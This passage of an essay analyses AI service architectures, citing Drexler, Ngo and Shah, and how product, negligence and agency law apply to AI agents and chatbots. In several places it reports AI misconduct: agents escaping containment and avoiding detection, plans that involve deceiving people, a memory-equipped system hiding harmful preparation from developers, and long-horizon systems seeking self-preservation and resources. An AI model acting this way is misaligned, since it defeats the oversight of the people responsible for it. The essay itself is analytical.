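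*From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026), a paper on customer service agents, reports a theorem by Spera that two agents can each be safe alone and still reach a forbidden result together, when that result requires a combination of abilities that neither agent has. In the workshop, the mail reader can change bank details and the payer can make payments, but neither can do both. The theft needs both abilities, so testing either service alone would miss it.

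Franco and Gershenson (2026) reach the same conclusion about combinations in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. They prove that no algorithm can tell, for every possible agent, whether it will run a program equivalent to some dangerous one. If the agent's context, its running time and the values it can handle are all limited, an algorithm can settle the question in principle. But the problem is then PSPACE-complete, and no known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case. Limits therefore help, though not enough to make a general safety checker practical. These results concern the hardest cases, so an engineer may still be able to verify a particular small system, such as a payment service that can send money only to five approved accounts.

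### Ngo's dilemma

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (January 2019), Ngo agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built one machine that could do everything. But he doubted that the services would remain both safe and competitive. He argued that the more powerful a service is, the harder it is to ensure it is safe by itself, while weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

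His first argument against weak services uses his own essay as an example. To write it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He accepted that an advanced AI might have separate parts, but doubted that people could specify what each part should do. Developers were already getting better results by training whole systems and letting them organise themselves. If a part doesn't need a job that people can identify, one could call each lobe of the human brain a "service", and the combination would be as dangerous as any other agent.

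Even when services are powerful, something has to choose the right ones for a large new task, combine them and see the work through. Ngo argued that this overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and might need arbitrarily long episodes. An episode is the period over which results count in training. A translator's episode ends when the text is finished, but an overseer in charge of building a factory might have an episode of several years. In that time, a system can gain a great deal by staying switched on and acquiring resources, so Drexler's argument about the translator no longer applies. The purchasing agent is a small-scale overseer with a one-month episode.

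Ngo also expected businesses to remove people from the process. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, a company has little reason to keep the executive and might tell the AI to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Shah expected human executives to stay for a long time, following the AI's advice much as drivers follow Google Maps and occasionally checking that it made sense. Ngo answered that such a person would be more like a board of directors, with the AI running the company and the human ready to stop it.

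His last complaint was that Drexler had replaced a vague idea of general intelligence with "a fuzzy notion" of a service, which makes sense for today's software but may not for much more powerful systems. The criticism is fair when people use the word loosely, since "run the company" can sound like a service too. Drexler's stricter definition requires naming the result, the resources and the deadline, which nobody can do for "run the company." It therefore excludes much of the work that companies most want to automate, unless they can divide that work into smaller jobs.

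### Whether large tasks come apart

Like Drexler, Shah expected developers to build collections of services first, because separate parts need less data and computing power. He agreed with Ngo that unified systems would follow. With enough data and computing power, he thought, a single system trained as a whole would do better at any particular task, as had already happened in image recognition and translation. Two years later he described this as a moving boundary. At any given time, people would use structured systems for the most complex tasks AI could manage. Unified systems would later take over those tasks, and people would use structured systems for harder ones.

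Drexler replied to Shah by email that a unified agent seems simpler only because its internal workings are hidden, and that whatever connects the different skills inside it could also connect separate services. He added that many skills have little to do with each other. An expert in organic chemistry rarely needs ancient Greek, and neither subject helps much with planning traffic, so the systems for each can stay largely separate. Shah suspected that these subjects look separate because human minds are too limited to use the connections between them. Neither had a decisive argument, but Shah and Ngo agreed that the dispute depended on whether large tasks can be broken into smaller ones. Trials of agents on long tasks have since begun to provide evidence.

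Even a task that divides neatly into bounded services may not be safe. Shah suggested splitting any long project between a plan maker, which thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and a plan executor, which carries out the next step. Both are bounded, and he at first said that the combination would have no drive towards self-preservation or resources. Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, asked why an hour's limit would stop the plan maker from producing a plan to cure cancer that involved deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah conceded that the plan could contain dangerous aims even though the plan maker would have none. He still thought this problem easier to deal with, because people could read the plan before anyone carried it out. But that check has the same weakness as Karnofsky's tool, which is safe only if its user can recognise a bad plan.

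Shah also thought Drexler's separation of learning from competence missed an important case. A system with an external memory can keep learning in use after its training has finished. To carry out a harmful plan, it wouldn't need to practise and fail in view of its developers. It could read textbooks, take notes and wait until the plan was likely to work. Agents now routinely keep notes, so this objection applies much better to them than to the systems of 2019.

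### The model after ChatGPT

In 2023 Drexler revisited his report in light of language models. He thought its general picture fitted events quite well, although the technology was unlike anything he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised jobs, but one language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler observed that a general model is easy to specialise, since instructions or a little extra training will turn it into a translator. His prediction looks good as a description of the jobs customers ask for but much worse as a description of the systems that do them, because one system can do many of those jobs.

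The difference matters for safety. In 2019 Drexler compared a well-optimised AI system to a racing car, which can't carry a busload of passengers because its designers have removed everything that doesn't add speed. He wrote that an efficient translator would never plan a route for a vehicle. But a language model instructed to translate can also plan routes, write code and draft persuasive emails. Its limits come from its instructions and the tools its harness provides, and changing these is much easier than adding a missing ability.

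Drexler acknowledged much of this. He had argued that packing every skill into one agent would add needless complexity, but he now wrote that language models had significantly weakened the argument, though not decisively. General agents seemed easier to build than he had thought, and he expected people to build them. He noted that a language model can play the part of an agent with bounded goals or propose plans for conquering the world, depending on its prompt. He expected most harm to come from careless, malicious or power-hungry people.

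His proposal for this new situation was the "open agency", where "agency" means something like an organisation. Some models propose plans, others criticise them, people choose, and agents with limited tasks carry out the pieces. He considered a single powerful agent riskier and harder to build than an equally capable organisation of this kind. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) had already rejected Drexler's general approach. Soares expected the separate systems either to lack what matters most in intelligence or to include one so capable that the whole problem of making AI safe would arise inside it. This is close to Ngo's dilemma, which the open agency doesn't escape. But the design gives people several points at which to inspect the work, which would be useful even if one of the models turned out to be dangerous.

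Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, argues that much of the confusion arises because every intelligence people knew before AI had evolved, so they expect any intelligence to have an animal's drives. The 2019 report had already listed continuous existence and self-modification as necessary for organisms but optional for AI. The incidents Bengio describes, in which agents escaped containment and tried to avoid detection, are hard to reconcile with the title of Drexler's article. They don't refute the narrower claim that such drives are optional, since Bengio himself partly blames training methods, which developers could change.

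Drexler has since brought together two years of articles in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where he calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity" and proposes directing it through structured workflows without autonomous agents. A sympathetic guide to his work, *how and why to read drexler on ai*, highlights the idea that coordinated small models could beat large ones at narrow tasks. If this held across most valuable work, it would answer the half of Ngo's dilemma about weak services.

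Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, credits Drexler with realising before ChatGPT that people would first encounter powerful AI as a set of services rather than as one inscrutable agent. This fairly describes the early chatbots, which answered a question and stopped.

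## The case for treating AI as a product

Karnofsky and Drexler described ways to build AI that would make harm less likely, but companies are free to ignore their advice. Product liability would give companies a financial reason to build safely, because it can make them pay for harm even if they took every care. It applies only to products, though, and whether an AI system counts as one depends on the country and, in the United States, on whether the claim is about a broken contract or an injury.

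### Goods and services in American sales law

Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, governs sales of goods. It gives buyers some protections that the contract doesn't mention, such as the implied warranty of merchantability, which requires goods from a regular dealer to be fit for their ordinary purpose. Someone who pays for a service can usually expect only reasonable care, plus whatever the contract promises.

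Many contracts cover both goods and services. In *Bonebrake v. Cox* (1974), a federal appeals court applied sales law to an entire contract to supply and install used bowling alley equipment, including the installation, because the contract's predominant purpose was to supply the equipment. Under this test, a contract to buy and install a water heater is a sale of goods, while a commission for a painting is mainly a contract for the artist's service.

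This test is all or nothing, and some courts have instead looked at what went wrong. In *Anthony Pools v. Sheehan* (1983), a man fell from the diving board of a pool that a company had built for him. Maryland's highest court held that the warranty covered the board, even if the contract as a whole was mainly for construction work, because his complaint was about the board. Lawyers call this the gravamen test, after the legal term for the central part of a complaint.

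Suppose a provider sells the joinery workshop a $900 computer with the purchasing agent installed, and charges $6,000 to monitor the agent for a year. The contract is mainly for a service, so under the predominant-purpose test the workshop would have no Article 2 warranty, even on the computer. Under the gravamen test, the workshop would have a warranty claim if the computer caught fire, but not if the provider's staff ignored an alarm.

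If an agent's software pays a thief, the case for treating the agent as a product depends on whether software counts as goods. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court held that it can. The court reasoned that a program becomes goods once someone puts it on a disc, just as a professor's lecture does once someone prints it. This reasoning works less well for a hosted agent, because the customer never receives a copy.

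In 2022 the bodies that maintain the Code added rules for "hybrid transactions", which combine a sale of goods with something else, such as services or a software licence. If the goods predominate, Article 2 governs the contract, although courts can still apply other law to the rest of the deal. If they don't, the buyer keeps the protections that relate to the goods, such as warranties, but Article 2's rules for the contract as a whole don't apply. In a state that has adopted the amendments, the workshop would keep its warranty on the $900 computer either way. A subscription to a fully hosted agent may not involve any goods, and then the amendments would make no difference.

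### What counts as a product, and as a defect

Someone hurt by a product may never have dealt with its maker, so injury claims usually fall under tort law, which covers wrongs that don't depend on a contract. American courts often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an organisation of lawyers, judges and scholars. Section 19 defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Electricity and other intangible things also count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property.

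Services don't count as products. In SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, the legal researcher Morgan Mitruka explains that services are not generally mass-produced and that the customer usually deals directly with the provider, which makes carelessness easier to prove. Courts have traditionally hesitated to call software a product, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

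A product can be defective in three ways. It has a manufacturing defect if it differs from its maker's design, like a cracked bottle. It has a design defect if the design itself is unreasonably dangerous, so that every copy has the same fault. Its maker can also be liable for failure to warn if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

Manufacturing defects, in which a unit departs from its intended design, should be rare in AI because every customer of a given version uses the same weights. If a lawyer argued that an agent that paid a thief had departed from a design that called for paying suppliers, the same reasoning would make every mistake a manufacturing defect. Developers also don't specify a model's individual responses in advance the way an engineer specifies a bottle.

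Design-defect claims are more promising for an injured person. Mitruka describes two tests that California courts use. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, considering whether a safer design was available and what it would have cost.

Suppose 10,000 firms use the same purchasing agent, and each firm receives five changes to suppliers' bank details a year. A safer design would phone the supplier about every change, at $2 a call, or $100,000 a year across all the firms. If one change in a hundred is a forgery that costs the firm $420, the calls could prevent up to $210,000 of losses a year, so the safer design is worth having on these invented figures.

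National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the usual search for a safer alternative design may not suit language models. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that developers can't say precisely why a model chooses one word over another. This is a serious problem when the complaint is about one sentence from a chatbot, but less serious for agents. Much of an agent's design is in its harness, which is ordinary software, so an engineer can show a court exactly where, for example, a rule about changed bank details would go.

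### Why makers should pay without proof of carelessness

The classic argument for strict liability, meaning liability without proof of negligence, comes from Roger Traynor, a justice of the California Supreme Court. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. Traynor agreed with his colleagues that she should win, but he thought she shouldn't have to prove that the company had been negligent. The whole court adopted his view in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), in which a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and hit its user on the head.

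Mitruka traces the argument to mass production. A customer who bought from a local craftsman could judge the work, complain in person and warn the neighbours. A factory's customer could do little of this, and would have struggled to find out who in a long production process had been careless. Traynor wanted to place responsibility where it would most reduce injuries. A manufacturer can anticipate dangers that its customers can't see, insure against the rest and add the cost to the price.

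All of this applies to agents. A provider with access to the records of 10,000 firms could spot a new kind of forgery after a few thefts, whereas each firm sees only its own mail. The provider could then change the harness for every firm at once. If it paid for the thefts instead, the $210,000 would add $21 a year to each firm's bill, which is far easier to bear than an unexpected loss. A victim would also find it very hard to prove that the provider was careless, because the evidence is in the provider's training records and test results.

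However, strict liability has less of an advantage for design defects than for manufacturing defects such as exploding bottles. Weighing a design's risks against the cost of a safer one is much the same as deciding, under negligence, whether a careful company would have chosen the safer one. California does help injured people by shifting the burden of proof. Once they show that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Since most complaints about AI are about design, this shift may matter more in practice than the formal difference between strict liability and negligence.

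### *Garcia*, *K.G.M.* and the ChatGPT cases

The most prominent American ruling on AI as a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character A.I. app, and his mother sued. The company argued that product liability couldn't apply because its app was a service.

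The ruling came in May 2025 on a motion to dismiss. At that stage a court assumes that everything the plaintiff alleges is true, and decides only whether those allegations would support a legal claim. The judge noted that courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products. But in 2022 a Florida trial court had accepted that the ride company Lyft's app was a product when a plaintiff claimed that its design had distracted a driver. In her complaint, Garcia objected both to what the chatbots had said to her son and to the app's design, citing the lack of age checks, the chatbots' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content.

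The court held that Character A.I. was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. It allowed the product liability claims to proceed on that basis, along with a negligence claim. It didn't find that the app was defective or that it had caused the death, and the ruling doesn't bind other courts. The case settled before the court reached the merits, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The court had decided the product question for some claims, at the first stage of one lawsuit. The National Law Review article reports the question as decided, while the Mondaq commentary describes it as still open.

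The distinction between design and expression should make agents easier to classify than chatbots. A chatbot's words do harm by influencing someone who reads them, as a book or film does. When the purchasing agent's model produces a payment instruction, the harness makes the payment without anyone reading the instruction. A company would find it harder to argue that such an instruction communicates an idea.

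The 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube in *K.G.M. v. Meta* came in a negligence case, so it is not another victory for the product label. K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. In March a Los Angeles jury found both companies negligent "in the design or operation of their platforms" (Fortune, 2026). *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform* (Huamani, 2026) reports an award of $3 million in damages, with a further $3 million recommended as punishment.

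The jury never considered product liability because, as Mitruka explains, the court had ruled in 2023 that social media platforms are not products, partly because they are intangible and people use them in such different ways. The court considered negligence more adaptable to new technology. The plaintiff then won under negligence, which weakens the claim that victims need product liability, although few victims could afford a five-week trial against two of the world's largest companies.

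On June 9, the judge denied Google and Meta a new trial. According to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026), she rejected their argument that they were shielded by Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Both companies appealed in July.

Other courts disagree about whether platforms are products. In *Neville v. Snap*, a case about drug sales on Snapchat, a Los Angeles court called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims continue. A federal court handling similar social media cases examined individual features, such as parental controls and tools for limiting time online, rather than classifying whole platforms. A court could likewise consider the purchasing agent's memory separately from its spending limit.

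Mitruka wants courts to go further and treat platform features as products, since companies design them centrally and distribute them to millions of people. Mitruka answers the objection that every user sees a different feed by arguing that a hammer is a product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture. This is persuasive for a feature like autoplay, which works the same way for everyone. Agents are a harder case because, unlike hammers, they change with use. Two workshops could start with identical purchasing agents, and by day 19 only one agent would have a thief's bank details in its notes. A lawyer bringing a product liability claim would have to argue that the original design was defective because it let the agent store an unverified claim as fact.

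Lawyers are already making arguments about memory in the San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). On February 3 a judge brought together twelve lawsuits in which people claim that ChatGPT injured them or contributed to a relative's death. In requesting joint proceedings, the plaintiffs listed "a persistent memory that stockpiled intimate personal details" among the features that allegedly made users dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings, as the National Law Review article notes. The February order dealt only with case management, so the words "Product Liability" in its title don't indicate whether ChatGPT is a product.

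In October 2026 Tech Justice Law, a group that represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits in San Francisco. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a separate claim over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If that argument succeeds, the company could defeat a negligence claim whether ChatGPT is labeled a product or a service.

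A court may also label AI for a purpose unrelated to injuries. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a federal court in Michigan had to decide whether a woman representing herself had given up the legal protection for her preparatory work by using ChatGPT. A litigant can lose that protection by revealing the work to an opponent. The court found that she had kept it, and described ChatGPT and similar programs as "tools, not persons". It meant that typing something into ChatGPT is not the same as telling another person. The court was not using "tool" in Karnofsky's sense or deciding whether ChatGPT is a product, so the phrase would not settle that question in an injury case.

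### The European directive

The European Union has settled much of this by legislation. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. According to the preamble, which guides courts in interpreting the rules, this applies whether customers keep the software on a device or use it over the internet. The purchasing agent would therefore be a product whether the provider or the workshop hosted it.

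The Directive doesn't apply to services as such, but it covers a "related service", meaning a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. Live traffic data for a navigation system is an example. Such a service counts as a component of the product if the manufacturer supplies it or has agreed to its use. Suppose one company sells a harness and arranges for another to host the model. The harness can do nothing without the model, so a court would probably treat the model as a component. If a fault in the model made the agent defective, an injured person could claim against either company.

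A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. In judging this, courts must consider the effect of any ability to learn or acquire new features after release. An agent with fixed weights and changing notes may not be "learning" in the engineering sense, and the Directive doesn't define the term. But the preamble states that a manufacturer remains liable for harmful behaviour if it designed the product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour, which seems to describe an agent with notes.

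For hosted agents, the Directive's greatest change is to extend the manufacturer's responsibility beyond the product's release. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release. It can't use this defence if the defect results from software, an update or a related service still within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Control includes being able to supply updates, so these exceptions can apply to a provider that can change its agent every week. If an update or continued learning substantially changes the product, the law treats it as a new product, and the ten-year limit on claims starts again.

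The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. If someone presents a plausible claim, the company must disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product doesn't meet mandatory safety rules intended to prevent that kind of harm, including any rules that require it to keep a log. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect was likely. The company can contest all these presumptions, but they would help someone who was injured by a long series of agent actions and had no access to the records.

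Companies can still avoid liability in some cases, for example by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control, although member states may restrict this defence. An outsider's part in causing the harm is not a defence in itself. If an outsider's forged email and a defect in an agent together caused an injury, the email would not reduce the provider's liability to the injured person, but that person's own carelessness could.

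The Directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for defects in the software. A hobbyist who published an agent's harness for free would therefore normally not be liable, but a firm that sold the workshop a purchasing agent containing that harness could be.

The new Directive applies to products placed on the EU market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Older products remain under a directive from 1985. An agent released in 2025 would start under the old rules, though a large enough update could arguably bring it under the new ones. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the new Directive into national law. A directive binds states rather than companies, so if a state misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't enforce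 the new rules directly against a provider.

### When the only loss is money

An agent that reads mail and pays bills is much more likely to lose someone's money than to injure them. Product liability developed to deal with injuries and damaged property, and it mostly excludes purely financial loss.

The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used professionally. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't give rise to liability by themselves. Only human beings can claim compensation, so a workshop that is a company couldn't claim anything for itself, even if the agent caused a fire that destroyed the building.

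American courts reach a similar result through the economic loss rule. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that chartered oil tankers sought compensation for repairs and lost income after faulty turbines damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court refused to allow a product liability claim because buyers should use contracts to protect themselves against a bad bargain. That was a maritime case, but most states follow a similar rule, though their exceptions vary.

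A single design fault, such as believing forged emails, could cause several kinds of harm:

| What the agent does after reading a forged email | US product liability | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $420 to a thief | Generally no | No |
| Orders a dangerous solvent, whose fumes injure a joiner | Yes, if the agent is a defective product | Yes, if the agent is defective |
| Deletes the owner's family photographs | Uncertain | Yes, if the agent is defective and the owner loses money as a result |
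| Deletes the workshop's order records | Uncertain | No |

The workshop would have to rely on its contract to recover the $420. The distinction in sales law can therefore matter more to an agent's customers than the one in tort law, because a buyer of goods can sometimes recover lost money for breach of warranty. But the Code lets sellers exclude the implied warranty with clear enough wording, and software contracts commonly limit what the supplier will pay. A small workshop that signs up online cannot negotiate these terms. Someone who has no contract with the provider, such as a supplier whose order the agent wrongly cancels, is even worse off. Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI over its legal costs, for example, relies on other kinds of claim.

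Legislators could extend product liability to financial loss, and Traynor's reasons would support doing so. The provider of a purchasing agent can prevent thefts more cheaply than its customers can, and can spread the cost of those it doesn't prevent. But legislators would have difficulty deciding which losses to include. Under the Directive, a product's defectiveness depends on its safety rather than its fitness for use. An agent that buys mediocre glue at a high price does its job badly, but few people would call it unsafe. If every bad purchase gave rise to a claim, the provider would be insuring its customers' business decisions. A narrower rule could cover unauthorised payments and exclude bad bargains, much as banking law distinguishes payments made with a stolen card from expensive purchases made by the cardholder.

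Without such a rule, developers have the least financial incentive to prevent the harm that agents are most likely to cause. If the same forged email deceived the agents of 5,000 workshops, the workshops would lose $2.1 million in total, and generally none would have a product liability claim.

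## The case for judging AI agents by their conduct

Suppose that each of those 5,000 workshops had hired a temporary bookkeeper instead of an AI agent. If a bookkeeper had copied new bank details from an email and later paid a thief, people would have asked whether a careful bookkeeper would have phoned the supplier first, not whether she had a design defect. Some legal scholars would judge AI agents similarly, because they think an agent resembles someone doing work for another.

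### Duty, breach and professional care

To win a negligence case, an injured person has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the law compensates. A duty usually exists when the defendant could have foreseen that carelessness would hurt someone in the injured person's position. A defendant breaches that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have.

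For skilled work, courts compare the defendant with competent members of the same trade or profession. Epstein Becker Green, a US law firm, expects that a court treating an AI system as a service would look for a similar standard. In fields such as medicine, law and finance, the profession itself often sets the standard. It applies to the work rather than the outcome, so a surgeon whose patient dies has not been negligent if a competent surgeon would have operated in the same way.

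Under negligence law, as under product liability, strangers generally cannot recover purely financial losses. But courts make exceptions, including for clients of careless professionals and people who relied on careless statements. The workshop would therefore have a somewhat better chance of recovering its $420 if a court treated the provider as a kind of professional, although the contract might still limit the claim.

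A negligence court can also consider everything that happened while the agent was running. Suppose the provider learns on day 10 that thieves are impersonating glue suppliers. Its software may have been reasonable on day 1, when nobody had seen this fraud, but a careful provider would now warn its customers or hold payments to recently changed accounts. American product liability law focuses on the product as sold, though some states also require makers to warn about dangers they discover later.

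*Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, which an insurer filed in federal court in Illinois on March 4, 2026, tests how far professional rules can apply to software. The insurer alleges that someone representing themselves in court used ChatGPT without supervision, and that ChatGPT interfered with a contract, abused the court process and practised law without a licence. According to Epstein Becker Green, the insurer notes in its complaint that ChatGPT scored 297 on the bar exam but that no state has admitted it as a lawyer. The case was still in its early stages on April 21.

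The firm presents the suit as an example of service liability, but the insurer isn't a client complaining of careless advice. Interference with a contract and abuse of process also normally require intent, which is hard to find in a program. According to a summary by Jones Walker, another law firm, the law professor Daniel Gervais and his co-author John Nay argue that courts have always inferred intent from conduct rather than by looking inside a defendant's mind, and that they attribute it even to corporations, which have no minds. Even so, the insurer would need to persuade the court to attribute ChatGPT's apparent intentions to OpenAI, which didn't know about this lawsuit when it trained the model.

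### Why more autonomy might mean a service

Gabison and Xian argue that as a system becomes more autonomous, people can more easily hold it accountable for its actions. A negligence rule, perhaps combined with liability for whoever put the system to work, may then suit such a system better than product liability.

Gabison and Xian describe two ways the person who delegates a task could be careless. One is negligent selection, as when a workshop gives an agent control of its payments without checking whether it can handle invoices. The other is negligent supervision, where the care required depends on the risk. An agent that designs a public library, chooses the materials and orders them needs more supervision than one that books a holiday. If an agent chooses other agents for parts of the job, Gabison and Xian would generally treat a bad choice as a failure of supervision by the person in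 charge.

Autonomy alone doesn't make something a service. A shop that sells a robot lawnmower has sold a machine, even if the mower runs unattended all summer. The argument for treating an AI agent as a service is much more persuasive when the provider hosts the agent, monitors its records and changes its software every few weeks, because the provider's staff are then doing continuing work that a court can assess.

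Gabison and Xian also see a difficulty with treating an agent as a worker. Such a relationship requires both sides to agree, and a language model can't meaningfully consent. Its behaviour may also change when a user rewords the same instruction. They note that many scholars therefore prefer strict product liability. In their view, whether software is a product or a service depends on the facts of each case.

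### Principals, agents and authority

Agency law covers one person acting for another. The American Law Institute summarised it in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). An agency relationship arises when one person, the principal, and another, the agent, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent can then create obligations for the principal. If the workshop's human buyer orders timber, the workshop must pay for it.

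The buyer has actual authority to do whatever she can reasonably believe the workshop wants, based on its instructions and behaviour. Suppose the workshop tells her to spend no more than $500 on any order, but introduces her to a timber merchant as "our buyer" without mentioning the limit. If she then orders $900 of oak, she exceeds her actual authority but has apparent authority, because the workshop's behaviour led the merchant to reasonably believe she could place the order. The merchant can insist that the workshop pay, and the workshop can take the matter up with her.

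Employers also have to pay for harm that employees carelessly cause in the course of their jobs. If the buyer hits a cyclist while driving to collect some glue, the cyclist can sue the workshop, even if the workshop chose and supervised her carefully. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. It doesn't usually cover independent contractors, such as a plumber with her own business. The main difference is that an employer has the right to control how an employee does the work, even if the employer rarely uses that right.

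If courts treated the purchasing agent as an employee, people outside the workshop harmed by its carelessness could claim against the workshop without showing which person had made a mistake. The Restatement rules this out because a program can't be a principal or an agent. Kolt (2026) quotes the relevant comment in *Governing AI Agents*: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Kolt points out that "at present" leaves room for a different rule as technology advances.

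Deborah DeMott, the law professor responsible for drafting the Restatement, still thinks the rule is right. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, reviews her article *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*. In DeMott's view, an AI agent is an instrument that a developer creates and a user deploys, and it isn't the legal agent of either, even if it can work without supervision. Mik welcomes this as a corrective to scholars who assume that software must be an agent in law because its makers call it one.

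The rule doesn't excuse the people who use the software. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) explains that the Restatement treats a program's malfunction like that of any other instrument, even if neither the designer nor the user anticipated it. Making the program a legal agent could weaken the user's responsibility. A principal generally isn't bound by what an agent does outside both actual and apparent authority, so a company could argue that its software had exceeded its instructions. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who argues that agency law stops being useful where the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI cause the most trouble.

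Kolt uses agency law to identify problems rather than to decide cases. He imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open what the agent may sell, how it may advertise and when it should check with the user. Agency law has long dealt with such gaps. It requires human agents to interpret instructions reasonably in light of what the principal wants, to pass on facts the principal would want to know, and to put the principal's interests ahead of their own. An AI agent may have no interests of its own, but Kolt notes that the company behind it does. The company might, for example, use a customer's confidential information to train new models.

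His comparison is weaker for remedies. Employers can encourage good work with bonuses, watch what their employees do and dismiss the bad ones. Kolt doubts that financial rewards or penalties would change an AI agent's behaviour, or that people could keep up with its actions. He and DeMott disagree less than the titles of their articles might suggest, since neither thinks that current law makes software a legal agent.

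### Air Canada and Workday

Courts can hold a company responsible for what its software does without deciding what the software is. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man in British Columbia asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could pay full price and claim the discount afterwards, but this wasn't the airline's policy, and Air Canada refused his claim. *Principals* (D’Souza, 2026) describes the airline's defence, which the tribunal said amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this "remarkable" and ordered the airline to pay.

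The tribunal decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relies. It examined whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, not what a careful chatbot would have said. The passenger recovered a purely financial loss, which he probably couldn't have done under product liability. But this was a small claim before a tribunal whose rulings don't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, which the passenger used to buy the ticket himself.

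*Mobley v. Workday* concerns software that helps make decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening platform, and all of them turned him down, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. American laws against job discrimination apply to employers and their agents, and Mobley argued that Workday was the employers' agent.

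In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let him pursue claims of disparate impact, which involve practices that disadvantage a protected group, even unintentionally. Lin read the complaint as describing software that was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than mechanically applying the employers' criteria. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, calls that sentence of her ruling pivotal.

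As Chang explains the theory, the agent was Workday, the company to which employers had delegated part of their hiring. A company can consent, hold property and appear in court, so the ruling is compatible with DeMott's position. Some accounts are unclear about who the agent was. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), for example, describes the theory as treating Workday's screening tool as the employers' agent.

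Workday could still object that employers don't control it, since they can't see how its software scores applicants. Chang replies that a principal needs only the right to control an agent and doesn't have to exercise it. Employers can override a rejection, switch off features, audit the results or end the contract. His test is how much the vendor's system influences the decision. He would exclude a company that supplies a database without scoring anyone, but the test would probably include the provider of a hosted purchasing agent.

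In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group of applicants to pursue the age discrimination claim against Workday together. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. The court has since approved a notice to potential members and ordered Workday to hand over its customer list, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*. Fellows (2026) reports in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* that the judge rejected most of Workday's latest attempt to have claims dismissed in mid-2026. The law firm Duane Morris describes that ruling as mainly procedural. The court had not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

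*Mobley* is therefore useful evidence that courts will consider whether the firm behind the software is liable. It won't establish how careful an AI system must be, because a disparate impact claim doesn't depend on carelessness.

### Proving that somebody was careless

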